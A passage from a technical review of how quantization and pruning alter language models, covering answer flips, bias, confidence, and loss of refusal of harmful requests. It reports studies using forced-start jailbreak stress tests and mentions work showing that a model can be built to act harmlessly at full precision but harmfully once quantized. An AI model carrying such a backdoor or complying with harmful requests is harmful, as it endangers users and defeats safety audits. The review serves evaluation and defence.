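How much compression changes a model's answers depends on the rounding scheme as well as the number of bits. In the 4-bit version above, every group of 32 weights had its own step size. On a larger set of 2,294 items, that version changed 11.0% of the answers, while a 4-bit version with a single step size for each weight matrix changed 74.9%. Even an 8-bit scheme can change many answers when it rounds activations as well as weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dutta and colleagues found that one such scheme changed 3.1% of the correct answers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 36.4% of those of Yi-34B.

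Model size matters as well, and devices run small models. *The Vulnerability Window* compares four 4-bit methods on reward models of six sizes. The test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of answers, and the model has to prefer the better one in each pair. The ranges below cover the four methods:

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy lost (points) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1 to 5.5 | 6.8 to 12.3% |
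| 1 | 0.0 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 9.2% |
| 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.3 | 3.6 to 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 2.4 to 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 2.3% |
| 8 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.1 to 1.6% |

A flagship phone in 2026 can hold a model of roughly 4 billion parameters. Models of that size typically lost less than a point on this test. Losses that small were not typical at 1 billion parameters, where the result depended heavily on the compression method.

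A benchmark can also be too small to reveal a loss. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard sample-size formula to this kind of comparison. Suppose the two versions disagree on a share ρ of *m* questions. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest change in accuracy that the test can reliably detect is at most about:

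2.8 × √(ρ / *m*)

If the original and compressed models disagree on 5% of 1,000 benchmark questions, the smallest accuracy loss the benchmark can reliably detect is 2 points. Detecting a loss of half a point would take nearly 16,000 questions, so a developer who finds "no significant loss" on a short benchmark may have used too few questions to detect one.

### Very low precision and harder tasks

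Damage grows quickly below 4 bits. When Almeida Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits by the simplest method, 94 to 100% of the models' token choices changed. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the mostly mild degradation at 4 bits from the complete breakdown of a model's computation that can occur at 2 bits. They argue that compensating for the rounding error is not enough to fix such a breakdown.

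In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The 2-bit versions often got stuck in loops, used up their token allowance or never finished reasoning. Each token took less time to produce, but the compressed model could produce so many more tokens that it took at least as long overall.

These results do not rule out every 2-bit model. Apple trained its 2-bit model with the rounding included. PrismML's phone build, whose weights are all +1 or −1, kept about 90% of the original model's average score.

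Compression harms performance on tasks with several steps more than on simple recall. With 8-bit and 4-bit versions from the same software library, Dutta and colleagues found flips on 2 to 4% of trivia questions but on 12 to 30% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025), low-bit versions of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lost up to 69.81% of their accuracy on the harder mathematical tasks. A likely reason is that a multi-step solution involves many small decisions, and one wrong digit early on makes the later steps wrong too. A developer whose app has to plan or calculate therefore learns little from a good score on short factual questions.

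### Changed answers behind a steady score

Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes, mainly on Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, but under the coarser schemes up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. One 8-bit scheme that rounded only the weights caused almost no flips. More answers flipped on harder tests. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU, but 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

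The newer results look similar. The 27-billion-parameter model that lost only 0.02 points gave different answers to about 1,000 of the 31,275 questions. Of these answers, 436 got worse and 430 got better, and the rest went from one wrong option to another. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* also has flip rates for each format, measured on 2,400 of the questions:

| Format | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
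|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, Q8_0 | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

Even at the same precision, restarting the server, switching its software or changing how it grouped requests altered up to 0.92% of the answers. The effect of the best 8-bit format was therefore barely distinguishable from this background variation, while the effects of both 4-bit formats were well above it. Most flip studies don't measure background variation, so some of the flips they attribute to compression may have other causes.

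*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) proposes reporting *correctness agreement*, the overlap between the questions that the two versions answer correctly. This would show a developer that two models with equal scores have different strengths, but not whether the differences matter. The evidence on that is mixed.

In one experiment in *The Vulnerability Window*, a reward model had to pick the best of 64 attempted solutions to each mathematics problem. Quantizing the reward model changed which attempt it picked on 14.6 to 65.7% of the problems, depending on the model and method. Many attempts had the same final answer, so the answer changed on only 2.6 to 9.6% of the problems.

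Results were worse on a set of 1,260 problems that each had one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be convincing. In the models below 8 billion parameters, simple 4-bit rounding caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. It had no clear effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. In a second family of models, simple rounding again tended to do harm, but another 4-bit method helped.

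Compression may affect open-ended conversation more than multiple-choice answers. Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Compressed models whose multiple-choice answers had often flipped wrote significantly worse replies than the originals, even though their accuracy had been about the same. Eighty conversations and an automated judge are fairly limited evidence, but this comparison is the closest to what a user of a chat app would notice.

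### Which answers change

Close decisions change first, and researchers have tested several explanations of how this happens. Wu and colleagues studied 16 language models. As *Sirius-Tiamat* describes their account, a decision with margin *m* in the reference model has roughly this margin after quantization:

*m*′ ≈ *c* × *m* + *b*

Here *c* is usually below 1, so margins shrink. If *c* is 0.9 and *b* is zero, a margin of 5 becomes 4.5 and a margin of 0.2 becomes 0.18. Neither answer changes, because shrinking alone never moves a margin past zero. But rounding also adds an error that varies from one question to the next. An error of −0.19 would leave a margin of 0.2 just above zero but push a margin of 0.18 below it. Shrinkage therefore means that these errors can change more answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that Wu and colleagues' fitted shrinkage predicted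 flip rates with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

The text classifier in *Sirius-Tiamat* behaved differently. Its *c* stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while *b* fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, so its margins fell by a roughly constant amount, with growing random error, instead of shrinking in proportion. *HiFA4* (2026), which tested 4-bit arithmetic on Huawei's Ascend NPUs, found narrower margins even on questions every version answered correctly. Almeida Felicio, by contrast, found that shifts at nearly undecided choices went up about as often as down. Whether margins shrink in general is unsettled, but all of these accounts imply that compression will change the close decisions.

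A model's scores for possible answers can also shift without changing the answer it gives. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) examined yes-or-no questions about pictures. Only 265 of 9,000 answers from LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, changed after quantization. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" shifted more at 4 bits than at 8. A second model, Qwen, showed the same pattern, but the effect was smaller.

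A model's confidence in an answer helps predict whether compression will change it. Averaged over six compressed versions of the text classifier, 23.4% of the answers in the least confident fifth changed, compared with 2.62% in the most confident fifth. An app that already sends low-confidence answers to a person for review would catch many of the changes.

Switching to another compression method may not fix large errors on a particular input. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The errors of two methods on the same pieces of web text had an average correlation of 0.82, so text that produced large errors under one method usually did so under the other.

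Compression may also mostly increase failures a model already had. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) looked at agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The failures before and after quantization had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% were new. For example, Gemma 4 already tended to call plausible tools that did not exist, and quantization made it do so more often. Developers could therefore recheck the reference model's known failures on the deployed build.

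### Perplexity and social bias

Instead of testing answers, developers often check a compressed language model's *perplexity*, which measures how well it predicts a sample of text. If the model gives the *n* actual tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.25 and the perplexity is 2. A compressed version that gives them 0.8 and 0.3125 has the same product and the same perplexity. But the second token is now much less likely, and another token may be the model's first choice. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization had roughly this effect, raising the log probabilities of some tokens and lowering those of others, so that much of the change cancelled out in the average.

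Tests of social bias show how far perplexity and behaviour can diverge. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) compressed three chat models with 3.8 to about 7 billion parameters and asked them 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. The questions concern people from different social groups and do not contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". Rath and Maliakkal ran each question five times and called it unbiased if the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype, and newly biased if the compressed version then chose it at least once.

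| Model | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | Newly biased, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit | Newly biased, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

At 8 bits, perplexity hardly changed and fewer than 1% of the unbiased items became biased. Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity at both 4 and 3 bits, but at 4 bits it had the most newly biased items. The paper's abstract puts the 4-bit rise in perplexity below 3% for all three models, but its results contradict this for two of them. The 4-bit Mistral is a better example of damage that perplexity misses than the 3-bit Phi, because the Phi's 83% rise in perplexity would alarm most developers.

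Compression may have strengthened an existing tendency to give these stereotyped answers, as in the agent study. Rath and Maliakkal argue that the answers must be new behaviour because the 16-bit model never gave them in five runs, but five runs are too few to show this. They used a setting that strongly favours the most probable answer. Under it, a model choosing between two options with underlying probabilities of 90% and 10% would give the less likely one about once in 1,500 tries.

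On average, though, the share of answers in which the models chose the stereotype rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. But where the 16-bit models had consistently chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it less often.

At milder compression, changes in both directions largely cancel out. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using one 8-bit and four 4-bit methods. They compared the 50 resulting versions with the originals on 13 bias tests. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 11.4% of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, and those changes were centred on zero.

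Individual responses were less stable. Even where the overall score had not changed significantly, 13 to 14% of the responses flipped on two of the multiple-choice tests and 21% on FMT10K, a conversation test. The 21% is harder to interpret because FMT10K counts only the last of five replies, so a small early difference can grow, and because an automated judge decides which replies are biased. On a test where the models had very high confidence in declining to answer, fewer than 1% of the responses changed.

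Hua and colleagues also found that the 4-bit versions changed four to six times as many responses as the 8-bit ones, and that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Training models to be less certain before quantizing them made more responses change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that uncertainty is a cause. Larger models were not consistently more stable, whereas flips in the reward models fell fairly steadily with size.

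Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. These changes cancelled out in the total, so a developer who checks only the overall bias score would miss them.

Other studies differ on the overall direction. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that bias in open-ended text worsened as precision fell, while refusal behaviour stayed intact. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the effect depended on the setting. No single correction would convert the reference model's bias score into the deployed build's.

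### Pruning compared with quantization

For the text classifier in *Sirius-Tiamat*, quantization preserved more answers than pruning did for the same saving in storage. The 16-bit file took up 804 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). These are the lowest flip rates among the versions that fitted each limit, on all 2,294 items:

| Size limit | Rounding weights | Deleting layers | Deleting four layers and rounding to 8 bits |
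|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MiB | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 600 MiB | 1.5% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 MiB | 1.5% | 58.3% | 2.5% |
| 450 MiB | 3.1% | none fits | 2.5% |

A combination of the two did best at the smallest sizes. Removing parts within layers was far more harmful. Removing a quarter of the units in one type of layer without retraining changed 45.3% of the answers.

Retraining can reverse some of these changes. Removing 12 of the 28 layers changed 44% of the answers on familiar kinds of items, and a short distillation run reduced that to 9%. On unfamiliar items, 45% of the answers still differed after the run. When only eight layers were removed, the same retraining raised the share of changed answers on familiar items from 2.5% to 5.8%.

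Pruning can also distort a model's confidence without changing most of its answers. Removing seven layers changed only 1.0% of the classifier's answers on the synthetic items, but its average confidence fell from 92% to 35%. An app that acts only above 80% confidence would have nearly stopped acting. Rescaling the confidence scores with one fitted number fixes most of the problem, but someone has to notice it first. *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (Misra et al., 2024) found that pruning also made image models' confidence less reliable, while quantization did not.

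In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal repeated their bias test on pruned models. One method they used, Wanda, removes the weights that contribute least, based on the size of each weight and its usual inputs. They report that 47 to 59% of previously unbiased items became biased when Wanda removed 70% of the weights, and conclude that pruning is categorically riskier than quantization. But removing that many weights also raised perplexity by 63% to 657%, so few developers would ship these models.

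A fairer comparison is between Mistral with half its weights removed and the 4-bit Mistral in their other study. Pruning raised perplexity by 3.5% and made 41% of the unbiased items biased, while quantization raised perplexity by 2.8% and made 5.6% of them biased. A developer looking only at perplexity would have thought the two models about equally good. This pattern did not hold for Gemma 2, where the same pruning raised perplexity by 46.5% but made only 1.3% of the unbiased items biased.

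The pruned models saved no storage or time on the Apple computers that Rath and Maliakkal used, because those computers stored and multiplied the zeros like any other weights. Pruning whole layers avoids this but causes the larger changes described above.

Concern about rare cases began with pruned image models. Rath and Maliakkal recount that Hooker and colleagues identified images that pruning affected disproportionately, and later found that compression increased the unequal treatment of underrepresented groups. *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression* (2020) also found that pruned image models could keep their overall accuracy while their performance became less even across classes. It changed the training objective, drawing on distillation, and this reduced the number of predictions that differed from the reference model's by a factor of up to 4.1.

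Rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. If a hazard appears in 1% of the test pictures and a model stops recognising it in half of them, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. According to the formula from Zhuang and colleagues, an ordinary benchmark would probably not detect a drop that small.

### Inputs unlike the test

Compression changes more answers when the inputs are unfamiliar. The text classifier had been trained on synthetic items with six kinds of question. *Sirius-Tiamat* also tested the classifier on 800 questions from four public benchmarks, in a format it had not been trained on. Compressing it to 8 bits changed 0.5% of its answers on familiar kinds of items and 3.4% on the public questions. Compressing it to 4 bits changed 4.3% and 21.4%, respectively.

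The reference model got only 37% of the public questions right. On 59% of them, its top option was less than 2.7 times as probable as the next, compared with 4% of the familiar items. The 4-bit version changed 171 answers, more than a fifth of the total, but accuracy fell by only half a point because 52 answers went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right.

Damaged pictures have a similar effect on image models. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested four image networks, quantized with three methods at four bit widths, on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression. In general, versions with fewer bits were less robust to the corruption. Random bright and dark pixels and a frosted-glass blur did the most harm, and changes in brightness did the least. Fewer bits also made the networks more sensitive to differences in how software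 decodes and resizes a picture, but more resistant to deliberate attacks. A test on clean pictures would therefore understate how much quantization reduces a camera's accuracy in bad weather.

Most of these experiments also do not run on the target device. Almeida Felicio and *Sirius-Tiamat* simulated most of their compression by rounding the weights and then running the model with ordinary arithmetic. *The Vulnerability Window* used a data-centre GPU. These results isolate the effect of rounding but leave out any further effects of the phone's own chip and software.

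A laboratory test also uses a fixed mix of inputs, but the mix a device receives depends on where people use it. At the rates measured in the experiments, the 4-bit classifier would change about 6% of its answers if a tenth of its inputs resembled the unfamiliar questions and the rest resembled the familiar ones, and about 13% if the split were even.

*Sirius-Tiamat* suggests estimating the risk by running the reference model on a sample of real inputs and counting how many of its decisions are close. This requires the developer to collect inputs from users' devices, but models are often run on those devices partly to keep that data private.

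## Experiments on compression: refusal and other safety training

After a chat model learns to write, its developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests. Compression later rounds the same weights that this safety training adjusted. A developer who checks only whether the compressed model still writes well may miss that it now answers requests the reference model refused.

Studies disagree about how often this happens. In June 2026, a comparison of 51 combinations of model and format found that many 4-bit versions refused much less. In November, a more tightly controlled study of three models found that 4-bit compression made one refuse less, made another refuse more, and had no clear effect on the third.

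Both studies include versions made with GPTQ and AWQ, which use calibration data to decide how to round the weights, usually to 4 bits. Both also include files in GGUF, the format used by the popular program llama.cpp. The digit in a GGUF variant's name, such as Q4_K_M, is roughly the number of bits per weight.

### Refusal can fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each in several formats. Every version received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition. The table reports quality as BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference answer.

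| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

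Seven of the nine are among the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two more of those 11, both made from a small Qwen model, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The GGUF versions did much better at similar sizes. An AI judge also labelled the replies, and by its labels no GGUF version with 4 or more bits changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Compression does almost nothing at 8 bits, so the changes of up to 2.6 points in the 8-bit versions give a rough idea of how much refusal varies anyway, which is far less than a fall of 50 or 60 points.

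Smaller drops in refusal are less certain because they depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them with both the judge and a program that searches for typical refusal phrases, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one 4-bit version of Mistral. The 3-bit Llama in the table lost 13.6 points of refusal, but by the judge's count no model in that format changed by more than 8.2 points, too little to meet the 10-point definition. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that all the dangerous versions stayed in that category under the second judge's labels.

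The quality scores are also somewhat suspect. Rounding a model's weights rarely improves it, so a rise of 8 points probably comes more from how BERTScore measures quality than from a change in the model's quality. This supports Kadadekar's main point, that developers cannot use such scores in place of a safety test. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in at least one model and negatively in another, so no quality threshold would have separated the safe versions from the dangerous ones.

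Kadadekar did find one warning sign that is quick to check. A model that refuses reliably tends to open its refusals in the same few ways, and the openings became more varied in the dangerous versions. A score built from four such features flagged 22 of the 45 compressed versions for full safety testing, including all nine hidden dangers and one near miss. But Kadadekar chose the features and the cut-off using these same 45 versions, so the score may do worse on others.

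### Paired tests with an 8-bit control

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya tested three chat models small enough for a phone: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya gave the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions the same prompts and compared overall rates, because even 8-bit compression changes some individual labels. The 8-bit version served as a control, showing how much the rates shift under nearly harmless compression. A 4-bit shift counted as an effect only if it was clearly larger than chance. Kaya specified the main tests in writing before collecting the data.

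There were two test settings. In the *forced start*, the model had to continue a reply whose opening already complied with a harmful request. This is a stress test, because refusal is weakest once a reply has begun to comply. In the *free start*, the model wrote the whole reply to one of 400 prompts designed to get around refusals. The table gives the change in how often each 4-bit model complied, in percentage points:

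| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18.0% of 562 requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, a shift of 6.2 points. The two versions disagreed on 101 requests. The 4-bit version alone complied with 68 of them, and the 16-bit version alone complied with the other 33. If compression had no overall effect, the disagreements should have split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 8-bit version shifted by only 0.7 points.

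In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Between the two, 54 prompts switched from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance. At 8 bits, the compliance rate differed from the 16-bit rate by 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance.

The 4-bit Llama's apparent gain in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests. On 210 harmless prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. On plainly worded harmless requests, the rate hardly changed.

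Signal detection theory can separate a model's general tendency to refuse from its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It converts the share of each kind that the model answers into a position on a bell curve, then takes the distance between the two positions. With Kaya's figures, the distance is 1.44 at 16 bits and 1.42 at 4 bits. Compression seems to have made Llama more likely to refuse this style of prompt, but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is a rough calculation, since the two tests treat partial answers differently. The evidence on harmless prompts is also thin, because only 22 labels changed, 17 of them towards refusal, and Kaya had not planned the comparison.

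### Is it the rounding error or just its size?

Kaya then asked what determined the direction of each shift. Refusal might be so delicate that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model the same way, or the direction might depend on the particular errors that rounding made. To find out, Kaya built copies of each model with errors of the same size but in different patterns.

The alarm neuron from the background section shows how this works. The *real error* is the rounded weight minus the original, which for that neuron's four weights is 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. One can add this error to the original weights, subtract it, rearrange it or change its size. With the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 3, and an alarm that sounds above 0.25, the results are:

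| Version | Error added to the four weights | Sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.28 | Yes |
| Real error | 0, +0.03, −0.02, −0.04 | 0.20 | No |
| Mirror image | 0, −0.03, +0.02, +0.04 | 0.36 | Yes |
| One shuffled version | −0.04, −0.02, 0, +0.03 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Half the real error | 0, +0.015, −0.01, −0.02 | 0.24 | No |
| Twice the real error | 0, +0.06, −0.04, −0.08 | 0.12 | No |

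The mirror image and the shuffled version change the weights as much as real rounding does, but neither stops the alarm, so for this input the pattern of the errors matters, not just their size.

Kaya did the same with billions of weights:

1. Kaya calculated the real error for every rounded weight and added it to the 16-bit model. The result behaved much like the true 4-bit build, with shifts of +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama. The rounded values themselves were therefore enough to cause the shifts.
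2. In the mirror image, Kaya subtracted the error instead of adding it.
3. In three shuffled versions, Kaya rearranged the errors at random within each group of 64 weights.
4. In three Gaussian versions, Kaya replaced the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of weights changed by the same total amount as before.
5. In two further versions, Kaya added half or twice the real error, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

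These are the resulting changes in compliance, in percentage points, for the two models and settings that had shown a shift:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| True 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
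| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, so random errors of this size did not push either model consistently in one direction. Reversing the real error reversed the shift, and increasing the error made the shift larger. Neither result from the reversed error was significant on its own, but both differed clearly from the real build.

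The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama, whose three shuffled versions all complied less and shifted on average by nearly half as much as the real build. Some of Llama's shift may therefore come from a general tendency of the model, or from something that shuffling within small groups preserves, but six random versions are too few to tell.

Half the error already made Llama comply 5.8 points less often but raised perplexity on ordinary replies by only about 0.5%. A developer who relied on a perplexity check would almost certainly have approved that version.

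Kaya also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. The real error shifted both models along that direction as expected, but several versions whose behaviour had not changed showed the same shift. Kadadekar found the direction nearly intact in every compressed version examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. So far, no measurement inside the model can replace testing its replies.

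*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that a developer can also exploit the rounding error to build a model that behaves harmlessly at full precision but harmfully once someone quantizes it.

### Why audits disagree

Both 2026 studies tested Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that the model refused 20.9 points less often with GPTQ and 22.7 points less often with AWQ. Kaya found that it complied 5.2 points less often with GPTQ and saw no clear change with AWQ. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Kadadekar and Kaya used different prompts and converted the model with different software, which would have produced different rounding errors.

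The format can matter as much as the model. In Kaya's forced start, three simple 4-bit schemes raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.1 to 8.0 points, and AWQ raised it by 4.8. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, left it almost unchanged, though it did more damage to the model's general predictions. In the free start, MXFP4 reduced Llama's compliance by 16.0 points, while AWQ had no clear effect. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, which agrees with Kadadekar's results for that format. However, Kaya ran Q4_K_M in different software from the other formats. A claim such as "4-bit Llama refuses less" therefore can't be judged without knowing the format and the program that made the file.

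An earlier audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), covered 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently the safest. One method, AQLM, kept Llama fairly safe even at 2 bits. The researchers' own set of prompts separated the methods more clearly than an existing set did.

Noisy labels can also make an ordinary result look alarming. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. They conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal, and they give the share of prompts on which the outcome changed and the share on which a refusal disappeared. Subtracting one from the other gives the share on which a new refusal appeared:

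| Model | Lost, 4-bit | Gained, 4-bit | Lost, 20% pruned | Gained, 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B, which Li, Huang and colleagues describe as severely degraded, refused 11 more of the 100 prompts than the original did. Across the table, gains in refusals roughly balance losses, so the figures do not show a general weakening. With 100 prompts, a net change of 3 or 4 could easily be chance. The lost refusals can still do harm, because a new refusal elsewhere does not help someone who receives a dangerous answer.

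The labelling was also crude. The program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". A full answer with an added warning would have counted as a refusal.

AI judges read the whole reply, but they also make errors. For the forced start, Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which version of the model had written each reply. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33), compared with 6.2 by the original judge's labels. With a different judge model, it was 11.0. The gap seems to arise mainly because Kaya had limited replies to 128 tokens. Many of Qwen's replies opened with a warning, began to comply and then hit the limit. Kaya counted these as harmful, whereas the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content. All three sets of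 labels show a shift in the same direction, but the largest estimate is about three times the smallest.

Results are more consistent for very small models under severe compression. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Quantization Breaks the Format*, studied tampering with the chat format, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. According to Kaya, they wrote the start of a compliant reply into the model's turn and found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Kaya noticed a related fault in an MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B, which failed to end its turn in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts and invented the user's next message. An app that relies on the model to stop after its reply could treat the invented text as a request from the user.

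### Compressing the attention cache

All the results so far concern a model's stored weights. A running language model also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in an *attention cache* to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the conversation, so it is an obvious thing to compress on a device with little memory.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only the cache of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. Their main measure was the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance. Ordinary noise can only raise this share because new refusals aren't counted. Noise seems to have had little effect, though, since rounding Qwen2.5-7B's cache to 8 bits removed only 0.2% of its refusals.

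The cache precision at which refusal failed varied widely between models. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. A cache setting that preserves almost all of one model's refusals can therefore remove nearly all of them from another model of similar size.

Mistral is the most worrying case for a developer because its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen's perplexity rose more than a thousandfold at 6 bits, so any routine check would have found the problem. Llama, by contrast, kept more than 98% of its refusals at 3 bits even though its perplexity had become very poor.

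At 2 bits, some models no longer distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Yi-1.5 9B complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate for safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how the cache shares its step size. Each token's entry has many channels, and a few hold much larger numbers than the rest. If all the channels share one step size, the small ones get only a few distinct values, just as one large weight of 7.0 would have forced the alarm's other weights to zero. If refusal depends on the small channels, it disappears, while perplexity hardly changes because it depends on the whole entry.

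This suggests two repairs: giving each group of 64 channels its own step size, or keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The table shows the share of refusals lost before and after the repair that Xu and colleagues recommend for each model:

| Model | Cache bits | Before | After | Repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% |
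| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | Groups of 64 | about 3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | Groups of 64 | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | Groups of 64 | about 3% |

The wrong repair can leave the problem in place. Using groups of 64, for example, reduced Qwen's losses only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of these models and the most likely to run on a phone, needed the most extra memory. On a phone, the model's weights would probably also be compressed, and these experiments do not show how the two kinds of rounding combine.

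### Repairing refusals after compression

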